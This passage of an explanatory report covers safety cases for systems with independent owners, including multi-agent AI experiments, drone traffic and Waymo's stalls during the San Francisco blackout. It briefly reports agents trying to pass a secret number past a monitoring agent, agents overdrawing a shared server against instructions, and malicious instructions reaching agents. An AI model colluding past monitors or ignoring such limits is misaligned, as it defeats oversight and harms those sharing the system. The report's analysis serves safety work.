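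The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents with a narrow assignment were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a danger when they found one. Across all models, the single agent's advantage was 24 percentage points, but it shrank to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence but not proof, because an AI model labelled these behaviours and knew how each run had ended. The behaviours explained the gap less clearly on the news task.

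Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder who could change any file in the project. For the drones, the lead's equivalent would be a Heron engineer with permission to rewrite Swift's software. The specification would be easier to share, but it was much less reliable without the lead.

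### Agents that serve different users

Paliskara and colleagues studied a situation closer to independent ownership, because their agents serve users who compete with each other. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and usually ran each arrangement 20 times. With a shared computing budget, separate Claude Opus 5 agents did less than half as well as a single agent, even when they could message each other. Teams without messaging reached only 7% of the best possible result.

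Larger teams also did worse. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25%. A test with four agents would have been a poor predictor of how sixteen would behave, so a successful trial with two drone operators may not be a good guide to how ten would perform.

Being able to send messages was not always enough. In another setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the agent that placed the order had been sent one user's particular request in at least 94% of completed runs, but the request had reached its working context before it ordered in only 47–67% of them. An assurer who checked only that agents sent their messages would have missed this problem. In the simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams that could share patient notes but not send direct messages booked patients successfully in 81% of runs, compared with 70%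 when they could send direct messages.

Changing the platform produced the most useful result for independent owners. The researchers repeated group orders and bookings that had failed with Opus 5. With nothing changed, the agents honoured the request in 46% of the repeats. This rose to 47% when only a lead agent could complete the order, and to 73% when the platform blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. The operator of a shared service can impose such a check without controlling anyone's agent. Similarly, the drones' traffic service could accept a new flight plan only after the drone operator's software had processed the latest positions.

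Shared inputs can cause problems just as missed inputs can, as they did for the groups of nine agents that all received the same number. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* reports that agents choosing between the two services at random, with the best fixed probability, could have completed an average of 7.4 of the eight possible jobs. A small amount of independent variation can therefore prevent identical agents from all making the same choice.

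### A broader survey of group failures

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests for 15 kinds of group failure, mostly with three to ten runs per condition. In one experiment, GPT-4o working alone asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous. In chains of agents that booked travel or placed trades, the same model did not ask in any of the 12 runs. For instance, it guessed which Springfield the traveller meant. A safety case for the chain would therefore have been wrong if it had assumed that the model would ask, as it did when tested alone.

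In a medical experiment, one agent in a chain of five recommended the wrong treatment after another had identified the right one. When the later agents had no reason to defer to the mistaken agent, the final plan was correct in all ten runs. When their instructions described that agent as highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can err.

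In another experiment, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power. The server penalised all of them if their combined requests exceeded that limit. If each agent asked for 8 units, each received only 2, whereas requests for 4 each would have been met in full. The agents kept asking for too much in total, even when told to put staying within the limit ahead of their own work. Huang and colleagues conclude that instructions alone are often not enough and that the rules of the shared system need to change.

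The small number of runs limits what these results can show. Ten runs without an error are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 26%. The same uncertainty applies to a reassuring result in the same study, in which two agents failed in all ten runs to pass a secret number past a third agent monitoring them. The difference between no errors and ten errors in the medical experiment is much stronger evidence, because chance would very rarely produce one so large.

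### From language models to physical infrastructure

Failure rates from these experiments are a poor guide to those in a power grid or an airspace. The researchers designed many of the tasks to create conflict, so failures were probably more common than they would be on an ordinary day. Each team of agents usually ran on a single model, while independent owners may use several. Most of the agents also took turns exchanging text, which voltage controllers on a grid don't do. The Iberian grid collapsed in seconds through voltage changes that no message could have stopped.

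The results apply more directly where language models do similar work inside infrastructure. An agent might book landing slots for Heron's drones, negotiate with Swift's agent over a shared charging station, or write the software that both use. Missed messages, excessive demands and untested combinations are plausible there for the same reasons as in the laboratory. The experiments are still more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting how often failures will occur.

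Such tests can also take a long time. Paliskara and colleagues report that running every arrangement once in 74 of their scenarios, one after another, would take about 370 hours, or just over 15 days. Unless the owners ran the scenarios in parallel, the drones' configuration would have changed before the test ended.

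## Keeping the case valid while the parts change

A safety case can become wrong even if nobody changes the system it describes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assuring robots, warns that a claim about a deployed system "can lapse without an obvious failure". Heron does not control how Swift's drones fly or how quickly the traffic service delivers positions, but the safety case for its own delivery drones depends on both.

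Any of these ordinary business decisions could undermine Heron's case:

- Swift retrains its collision-avoidance model, and its drones begin to turn left where they used to turn right. The companies' joint trials covered only the old behaviour.
- The traffic service buys cheaper ground sensors that take half a second longer to confirm a detection. Its messages look the same, but the positions in them are older.
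- Both companies double the number of drones they have in the air. Each drone then meets about twice as many of the other company's drones, so close encounters rise from one flight in 200 to one in 100. Trials that supported a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 flights now support only 2 in 10,000.

A larger fleet also gives a rare fault more chances to appear. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a way to renew confidence as a fleet grows. If engineers already have strong grounds to believe that a system has no dangerous faults, *n* hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. Testing for 10,000 hours without a failure could therefore support a small fleet's first 100,000 hours of operation, and those hours, if also free of failures, could then support a larger fleet. Without such grounds, *n* hours without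 a failure give only an even chance of another *n*. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the tenfold prediction is justified for learned systems. In the suburb, an update by any of the three companies could also make the earlier hours less relevant.

### Notice of changes

An owner planning a change should tell everyone whose safety case cites one of the owner's claims. The notice should identify the new version, its start date, the published claims it might affect and the evidence that they still hold. For a learned component, it should also describe any known change in behaviour, even one that the contract allows. The contract might allow Swift's new left turns, for example, but Heron may have tuned its own software to the old ones.

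Swift can judge whether its drones still meet their contract, but Heron must judge whether its own safety argument still holds, because only Heron knows everything that argument relies on. A coordinating body or independent assessor should decide about encounters that neither company's case covers, such as those among three drones. The owners also need a rule for disagreements. For instance, they could agree to give two weeks' notice of an update, during which the assessor may block it. An urgent security fix could go out immediately, with lower speed limits until the others have checked it.

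Reviewing every update in full would be slow. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act handles updates to high-risk systems. A change of purpose, or an unplanned change that affects compliance, can trigger a new assessment. A provider can also define some changes in advance, such as periodic retraining within set limits, and have them assessed at the start. Swift could similarly agree to retrain monthly, provided each version passes the same 2,000 simulated encounters with Heron's current software. Lee and colleagues recommend comparing each new configuration with the previous one and keeping dated evidence for both.

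AI suppliers give much less notice than this. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their AI models over the Internet. All nine used versioned names, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. Only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases.

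The study covered only public information, so large customers may have negotiated better terms. The problem is also not mainly technical. Replicate, for example, hosts other developers' models and identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check that it has not changed.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a new evaluation, and measurable drift on a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to a component, such as a filter or the standing instructions given to the model, would require a logged notice. The third is probably the most useful for independent owners, because it doesn't depend on the supplier noticing that behaviour has changed.

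If Swift refuses to give notice, Heron can put an expiry date on every claim that relies on Swift. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly recommends that a case about whether an AI model could covertly work against its developer include a justified period of validity and a list of observations that would make the case invalid. Heron could also compare how Swift's drones behave in encounters from week to week. Testing an AI supplier's model from outside may be harder, because six of the nine companies had terms that restricted benchmarking or could be read that way.

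### Indicators for assumptions

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to check their safety cases against data from use. They do this with safety performance indicators, each of which ties a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. Under the standard, companies can't rely only on indicators that count harm that has already happened, and must also use some that give early warning.

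For the drones, the companies could agree on indicators like these:

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Who measures it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions are at most 2 seconds old | Oldest position received each day | Warning at 1.7 seconds | Heron | Traffic service |
| At most 50 drones are over the suburb | Largest number in the air at once | Warning at 45 | Traffic service | Heron and Swift |
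| One flight in 200 has a close encounter | Close encounters per 1,000 flights | Review above 5 | Traffic service | Heron and Swift |

In the first assumption, a position's age is the time from detection to arrival. Suppose the oldest positions are now 1.4 seconds old, and their age rises by 0.1 seconds a month as the service takes on customers. The warning then comes after three months, when Heron's 70-metre gap still leaves 36 metres of separation. Heron and the service have another three months to add capacity or agree on a larger gap. If a drone receives a position older than 2 seconds, its own software has to slow it down immediately, without waiting for Heron and the service to act.

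Early warning matters because confidence in an argument's assumptions can be lost before any visible breach of safety, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). When an indicator crosses its threshold, possible responses include lowering speeds, shrinking the operating area and grounding the fleet, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024).

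An indicator can also look healthy while its claim is false, for example if the service goes back to counting a position's age from publication. Heron could detect this if the service also sent it the positions of Heron's own drones. If a drone is flying straight at 15 metres per second and the service reports it 45 metres behind its true position, the data was 3 seconds old when it arrived, whatever age the service reports.

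In a dynamic safety case, software links such measurements to the argument and re-evaluates the claims as data arrive. *ACCESS* (2024) demonstrates this for an underwater vehicle, but only in simulation because the vehicle was not ready for sea trials. The software can mark a claim as unsupported within seconds, but people must still decide in advance which measurements would undermine which claims.

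Monitoring another owner's system requires access to its data. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want AI developers to provide interfaces that let the people who bear the risk see safety evidence and add their own checks. Without such access, Heron can measure only what reaches its drones. It would notice positions that arrived late but not that the service's computers were nearly at full capacity, so its warnings would come later.

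### Departures that nobody foresaw

One objection is that people can only write indicators for problems they have thought of. Ratiu and colleagues accept that no set of indicators may be enough for a complex system in a changing environment. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by counting losses that occurred without warning from any lower-level indicator.

If the traffic service records 20 passes closer than 40 metres in a year, and no indicator crossed its threshold before eight of them, the indicators missed 40% of the known close passes. Engineers should investigate those eight first. This method works even when nobody foresaw the cause, because the service can measure the distance between two drones without knowing why they came close.

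Counting near misses is only a partial answer, since some accidents happen without any near misses first. The service also can't count passes by aircraft its sensors don't detect. As with the helicopters and airliners near Reagan National Airport, the count helps only if someone with the power to change the routes looks at it.

### Certificates that machines exchange

Indicators track a known set of neighbours, but some systems connect for the first time in use. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) proposed that each system carry a Digital Dependability Identity, a machine-readable model of the system's safety claims, their evidence and what the system needs from others. The owner maintains it throughout the system's life, and a central registry lets other companies check it for compatibility while protecting trade secrets.

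Conditional Safety Certificates, or ConSerts, are a limited first version of the idea that systems can use while operating. Each certificate contains several possible guarantees, ordered from most to least demanding. Simple AND/OR logic links each guarantee to demands on other systems and to "runtime evidence", such as confirmation that a sensor is working. Safety experts check the argument and issue the certificate beforehand, so the machines only have to work out which guarantee currently applies.

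Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, apply ConSerts to two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the leading truck, and software controls the speed of the follower. The minimum safe distance is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*c*,

where *v* is the follower's speed, *t* its reaction time, *a* its greatest acceleration and *b* its weakest braking. The leader's speed is *u* and its strongest braking is *c*. The first three terms give the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the leader needs.

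At 80 km/h, a communication delay of 300 milliseconds adds at least 6.7 metres to the safe distance. If the leader overstates its speed by 2 km/h and can brake at 9.81 m/s², the follower needs about 1.2 metres more. For an error of 4 km/h, it needs about 2.5 metres more. The certificates link these conditions as follows:

| Leader's working speed measurements | Leader guarantees | Follower's mode |
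|---|---|---|
| Wheel sensors and a calculation from engine speed | Reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high | Short following distance |
| Calculation from engine speed only | Reported speed is at most 4 km/h too high | Longer following distance |
| Neither | Nothing | No automated platoon |

The first two modes also require a delay below 300 milliseconds and a reliable reading of the follower's own speed. A broken wheel sensor therefore leads to a longer gap instead of an accident or an unnecessary shutdown. Reich and colleagues make the follower responsible for the safety of the pair, because only it can open the gap if the radio link fails.

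Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute that helped develop ConSerts, describes two kinds of automated check in its handbook *Overture*. Software first checks whether the systems' certificates could fit together in principle. Monitors then exchange live guarantees for as long as the systems cooperate. Both checks depend on a shared vocabulary, and the handbook names standards bodies as the expected source.

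*Dynamic Safety Certification* (Möhrle, 2020) proposes that a safety engineer approve each new arrangement of machines in a factory, with software speeding up the work. Vehicles in a platoon would instead approve each other automatically. Drones that meet in mid-air would also need automatic approval.

ConSerts have had only limited trials. The truck example was a design exercise, not a road test. The European research project SESAME, which ended in 2023, developed executable versions of the identities for groups of robots. The EU's summary of the project, CORDIS's *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems*, reports successful industrial evaluations but gives no accident or failure rates.

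*Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes one SESAME application in more detail, with three rescue drones tested in the field and in simulation. In one scenario, a battery overheated and its charge fell from 80% to 40%. Without the new tools, the drone returned to base, whereas with them it continued until its estimated probability of failure reached 90%, at about the time the mission ended. Availability rose from 80% to about 91%. Availability measures useful work and is weak evidence of safety, since few operators would want a drone with a 90% chance of failure above a crowd. One control platform managed all three drones, so the trial did not test cooperation between independent owners.

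Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, review ConSerts after more than ten years of work. They write that ConSerts cover only "foreseen variants" and that the lack of common formats for exchanging safety information remains a significant obstacle. They also argue that one system must organise each cooperation and take responsibility for its safety. The following truck can do this, but when a Heron drone meets a Swift drone, neither is the obvious choice. The companies could give the role to the traffic service, if its owner accepted the liability.

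If Swift refuses to issue certificates, Heron's drones can fall back on a default mode that requires no assumptions about Swift, such as staying 150 metres away from Swift's drones. Heron would lose some speed and routes, but its safety argument would still hold as long as it can detect Swift's drones by itself. A false certificate is more dangerous than a missing one, so Heron should accept only certificates signed by an assessor it trusts.

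### Stopping one part or the whole

When an argument fails, somebody may have to stop the system. Heron can ground its own drones, the traffic service can reject new flight plans, and the aviation regulator can ground everyone. A regulator's order often comes after the harm, though. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit.

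Stopping can cause harm. A drone can't stay in the air once its battery is empty, and driverless taxis that stopped during San Francisco's blackout of December 2025 held up other traffic. Suppose 40 drones are over the suburb when the traffic service fails, with only 25 clear landing sites. An order to land immediately would send at least 15 drones to occupied sites or into gardens. A safer plan would stop new take-offs, then land the drones with the least battery charge first.

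This suggests giving more people the power to order a mild stop than a severe one. Any of the three companies might be allowed to pause all take-offs for 15 minutes if it records a reason, while only the regulator could order every drone to land. The time limit and the record would discourage Heron from pausing Swift's flights during the dinner rush.

People are sometimes too slow to order a stop. In the Iberian blackout, 27 seconds passed between the transformer shutdown near Granada and the loss of the last link to France. An automatic limit needs a trigger, an action and a rule for restarting. For example, a Heron drone might slow down when its data are more than 2 seconds old and resume normal speed only after its data have stayed less than 1.5 seconds old for ten minutes. With a single threshold for both, small fluctuations could make it slow down and speed up repeatedly.

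Limits that owners set separately can interact. If the service's data become 3 seconds old, Heron's drones might start to land, while Swift's, whose limit is 4 seconds, keep flying. Heron's drones would then descend through the heights where Swift's are flying, while the position data for both are unreliable. Each company's limit is reasonable by itself. Spain's power plants had the same problem, because each one that disconnected to protect itself raised the voltage for the rest.

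The owners therefore need a common list of automatic actions, with their triggers and effects on neighbours. They can then simulate a failure of the traffic service in a shared test environment and watch all the responses together. They might find that Heron's drones should hold their height for 20 seconds before landing, or that each company needs its own landing sites. If Swift won't disclose its limits, Heron can reserve sites and keep its landing routes away from Swift's usual heights. Heron still won't know what Swift's drones would do in an emergency that has never occurred.

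### Incident reports and joined logs

A single owner may see too few incidents to recognise a pattern. If ten drone operators each have the same kind of near miss once every two years, each will probably treat it as bad luck, but if they pooled their reports they would see about five a year. A useful report includes the software version of every system involved. UL 4600 already requires companies to link indicator data to the configuration that produced them.

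Operators have reasons not to report near misses, including lawsuits and bad publicity, but airlines still share such reports. The drone companies could do the same by sending theirs to a neutral body that removes names before passing on the lessons. A regulator could also make reporting a condition of permission to fly.

Finding a cause usually requires logs from several owners, but Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary and are not linked by default. Suppose a Heron drone passes 18 metres from a Swift drone. The service's log shows that a sensor detected Swift's drone at 12:00:00.0 and that the service sent its position at 12:00:01.2. Heron's log shows that the position arrived at 12:00:02.6. Together, the logs show that the data were 2.6 seconds old on arrival and that 1.4 seconds of the delay arose between the two systems, perhaps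 in a mobile network that neither company owns. Each company could reasonably blame the other if it had only its own log.

Joining logs requires a common reference number for each encounter and clocks that agree closely. If the two clocks differed by a second, the investigators could not tell where the delay arose. The companies also need to trust each other's records. Each can sign every entry digitally and include a code calculated from the previous entry, so that later changes can be detected. The signature proves that the entry has not changed since the company signed it, but does not prove that what the company recorded was true.

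For AI agents, Reid and colleagues also recommend taint tracing, in which the system tags each instruction or piece of data with its origin and passes the tag along at every handover. If an agent that books landing slots acts on a malicious instruction, investigators can follow the tag back to the organisation where the instruction entered.

Companies can keep most of their logs private and give an independent investigator only the entries from the minutes around an incident. If an owner refuses, a regulator or court may be able to compel the release, provided the records exist. Spain's investigators never established why some power plants disconnected, partly because records were missing. Heron can at least keep its own complete logs and record nearby aircraft with its cameras. These records might show that a Swift drone turned the wrong way, but not whether a new model, an old map or late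 data caused the turn.

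## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, stopped in the street. Some blocked ambulances, fire engines and buses. The event is unusually well documented because Waymo and the city both filed accounts with a state regulator, and city supervisors questioned the company in public in March 2026.

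### Who ran what

No organisation ran all the systems involved. The last column of the table is an inference from each owner's role.

| Owner | What it controlled | What it was best placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E, the electricity utility | The power supply, including the substation that caught fire | Which areas had no power |
| San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) | Traffic signals, and the Muni buses and trams | Which signals were dark |
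| The city's emergency and fire departments | 911 dispatch and fire crews | Which streets the crews needed |
| Mobile phone companies | The links between the cars and Waymo's staff | Where those links were weak |
| Waymo | The cars, the remote staff who advise them, and a hotline for emergency crews | How many cars were waiting for help, and where |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Permission to drive on public roads | What Waymo had reported about its cars |
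| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Permission to carry passengers | What Waymo had reported about its service |

The city had the most immediate need to clear the streets but little formal power over Waymo, because state agencies issue the permits. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo chose to comply, as an owner in a collaborative system of systems may.

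### The afternoon and evening

The times below come from Waymo's filing to the CPUC (Waymo, 2026) and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

- **Noon:** the first signals go dark. For several hours, Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble.
- **2:18 p.m.:** dispatchers send firefighters to the PG&E substation. A Waymo is blocking the street, and the crew has to move it so that other units can get in.
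- **3 p.m.:** Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power.
- **5 p.m.:** the cars' requests for help rise well above the usual number, and remote staff take longer to answer.
- **5:14 p.m.:** dispatchers send out an ambulance. A stalled Waymo stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late.
- **5:32 p.m.:** a building is on fire near Grant Avenue. The city tells driverless car companies to avoid the area and repeats the message five minutes later. A Waymo still blocks one of the fire units, and at 5:53 a dispatcher is on hold with the company about it.
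- **5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up its efforts to park or recall the cars.
- **6 to 8 p.m.:** the city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, because a car without a passenger still has to get through dark intersections to reach its depot.

### Checking the figures

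The blackout affected nearly a third of the city according to Waymo, and roughly 30% according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*.

Waymo said in a blog post soon after the event, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had "successfully traversed more than 7,000 dark signals" on the Saturday of the blackout. The figure presumably counts crossings, so it could include the same signal many times. Nobody outside the company has published a count to compare with it.

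Waymo has not said how many different cars stalled during the blackout. It told the CPUC that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Those cars logged 1,593 "stoppage events", or nearly two per car. The most widely repeated figure, more than 1,500 cars, is wrong because it treats each event as a separate car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), an account of the March hearing, mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA also gives a figure above 1,500, but Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in San Francisco.

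The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as traffic jams, so it overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo later counted 62 cars that its staff or tow trucks had to collect. SFCTA says there were at least 63, and both figures are consistent with the 96% figure.

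Waymo first tried to keep the number of stops secret. The transcript in CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026) shows that on 9 January the judge asked whether even the raw number was confidential, and Waymo's lawyer said yes. The lawyer argued that competitors could combine the number with a map of the dark traffic signals to work out how heavily Waymo used its fleet. Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily published the number, but it still treats the detailed records as confidential, so the city doesn't know where the cars stopped or for how long.

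City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. News reports describe a 53-minute wait on hold, but SFMTA says more precisely that one person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The other 30 calls averaged about three and a half minutes.

Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency crews moved its cars during the blackout, and the city knows of at least four. The city thinks its count is too low because its staff were busy with the emergency.

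According to KQED, Waymo said in March that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars. If 70 was the whole workforce, fewer were on duty at any moment. SFCTA says Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars at the hearing, so it is unclear how many people were answering requests on 20 December.

### How one power cut stopped many cars

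Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns in order of arrival. Sometimes a car sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The operator sends advice rather than driving the car, and the car waits until the advice arrives.

Cars normally need help for unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out over time. The power cut made hundreds of cars request help for the same reason at about the same time. It was a common cause, like fog that makes two safeguards fail at once, but here it overloaded the people who were supposed to help.

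An invented example shows how quickly a queue can build. Suppose 70 operators each take 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 140 requests a minute. The cars send 200 requests a minute for ten minutes, then 100 a minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Delay for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 5 | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| 15 | 400 | 2.9 minutes |
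| 20 | 200 | 1.4 minutes |
| 25 | 0 | None |

The ten-minute surge causes delays that last 25 minutes. A car that sends a request between about the fifth and eighteenth minutes waits at least two minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage event.

A smaller outage would have given almost no warning. At 130 requests a minute, the operators in this example would keep up, apart from brief delays when several requests arrived together. This may be why, as Waymo's lawyer told the CPUC, the strategy had worked in earlier, smaller outages. Those outages were evidence that the staff could handle the demand at the time, but little evidence that they could handle 50% more.

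The real numbers must have been different. If the 7,000 crossings were spread over the 11 hours from noon, they averaged about 11 a minute. Even if they all took place within three hours, they averaged 39 a minute, which 70 people could easily handle at 30 seconds per request. Either fewer people were available, or requests took much longer than 30 seconds, or the cars sent repeated requests or requests for other reasons, such as the traffic jams around them. At three minutes per request, for example, 70 people could handle only 23 a minute.

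Several outside specialists told Axios they suspected the blackout had interrupted mobile phone service, which would have cut cars off from the remote staff. In its own accounts, Waymo blames the backlog of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. The two problems need different fixes, since hiring more operators would not help a car that cannot reach them. Records of when each request left a car, when it reached Waymo and when someone answered would settle the question.

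### The assumption that failed

Part of the safety argument for these cars was presumably that a car that cannot determine whether it is safe to go at a dark signal stays stopped until a person confirms that it can, which keeps it from driving into cross traffic. The argument has some merit, because a wrong guess at a busy intersection could kill someone. But it assumes that a person will answer promptly and that a stopped car does little harm in the meantime, and both assumptions were false during the blackout.

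The hotline was meant to let emergency crews get stalled cars moved. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in the cars' requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, so this safeguard slowed down for the same reason that the cars had stalled.

Waymo was the owner best placed to find the problem. It knew how often its cars asked for confirmation at dark signals, how long an answer took and how many people could answer. The only outside information it needed was the size of a plausible power cut, and it could have tried a range of values without asking PG&E. A control-based hazard analysis would also have covered what happens when the confirmation comes too late.

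The hotline had also failed during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025. City dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, according to SFMTA. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The city knew six months before the blackout that the hotline could fail, but it could not order Waymo to fix it.

Waymo has acknowledged that it set up the confirmation rules early in its deployment and had to adjust them to its current scale. The old rules could become inadequate even if no other owner changed anything. If each car requests confirmation equally often, doubling the fleet doubles the number of requests in a blackout, but the number of operators stays the same unless someone increases it.

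### Whether joint testing or notice would have helped

A road test with a handful of cars would probably have missed the queue, because a few cars cannot overwhelm 70 remote staff. Waymo could have found it alone by simulating a blackout with 800 cars and the remote staff. Testing with the city would have been more useful for the hotline. If the fire department had rehearsed a large power cut with Waymo, someone would have had to call the hotline while its staff were handling a simulated surge.

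Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless car safety, told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. The city has similarly asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and to make companies test them with public agencies, on paper and, where an agency asks, on the road. The city has found that companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending, as the drone companies near Dallas did.

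More notice would probably have made less difference. Waymo's cars were detecting dark signals five hours before the backlog became serious, and the company's own buildings had lost power by 3 p.m. But Waymo lacked a rule for acting on this information, such as starting to take cars off the road once the number of waiting requests passed a set limit. The city's messages about the Grant Avenue fire reached driverless car companies as well, yet a Waymo was still in the way. At the March hearing, the city's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to connect such messages directly to its software, but the company's representative could not commit to that.

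### Waymo's changes

Sam Cooper, Waymo's manager for incident response, told the supervisors, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. By then, Waymo had added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It had also given staff a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason for the dark signals so that they request help less often. The company also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents and given hotline staff more training, but it did not say how many people it had added.

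Waymo needed an early-warning indicator like this alert before the blackout. Reducing the number of requests may help more. In the invented example, the queue never grows if the cars send 30% fewer requests. Getting the same result by adding staff alone would take 100 operators instead of 70.

But a car that requests confirmation less often makes more decisions without a human check. Waymo says its 7,000 crossings passed without incident. By the calculation used for the driverless shuttle, that record would support an incident rate below about four in 10,000 crossings. However, a person confirmed some of those crossings before the car moved, so the record for unassisted crossings is shorter. Waymo could strengthen its case by reporting assisted and unassisted crossings separately.

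Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking to address. Some outside specialists see it as a sign of worse to come. Koopman called it a preview of an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, said the blackout was not a rare case because "California loses power all the time". *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Roy, 2025), a Reuters analysis, reports that experts called for regulation of remote operations.

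These positions are partly compatible. Waymo may have fixed the queue that formed in December, but an earthquake could still make the fix fail by cutting mobile service or blocking the roads to the depots.

### The state proceedings

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. They include several that bear directly on the blackout:

- Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.
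- Local emergency officials can send an electronic order to clear an area. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.
- Companies must report immobilised cars and submit a safety case. They must also tell the DMV how they decide the number of remote staff, and how long those staff take to respond.
- After an incident, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area, hours or types of road.

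DMV officials explained the last two at a State Assembly hearing in June, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026).

Under the rules, city officials can now order cars out of an area, whereas in December they could only ask. But neither a quick answer on the phone nor an order to leave does much to move a car that is waiting for confirmation or has lost its connection. The staffing information may prove more valuable, since the DMV could use it to repeat the queue calculation with real numbers. The DMV would need to ask about the worst plausible hour, because average response times would look good in almost any month.

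The CPUC has moved more slowly than the DMV on emergencies. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the DMV's rules leave the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis unchanged. The city asked the commission to take up disaster planning early and to reject secrecy claims about stoppages. On 4 September, Baker, the commissioner in charge, proposed a first set of changes in *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covering exemptions, the reinstatement of permits, changes to where and when cars may operate, airports, and vehicles built without driver's controls. The proposal does not cover stoppages or emergency plans, although the proceeding remains open. The commission could vote on the proposal from 8 October.

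On 14 August 2026, the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Waymo said it would expand gradually. A state bill, SB 1246, proposed requiring companies to clear an obstructing car within five minutes if it can drive and within 30 minutes if it needs a tow or a field crew (California Legislature).

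The DMV has since restricted Waymo over a problem with no direct connection to the blackout. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that from 11 November 2026 the DMV barred the company's cars from California's freeways, after some of them drove into a closed construction zone and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. The ban stays until Waymo corrects the issues (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). It shows that the state can bar a driverless taxi service from one kind of road without shutting it down.

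### What one event cannot prove

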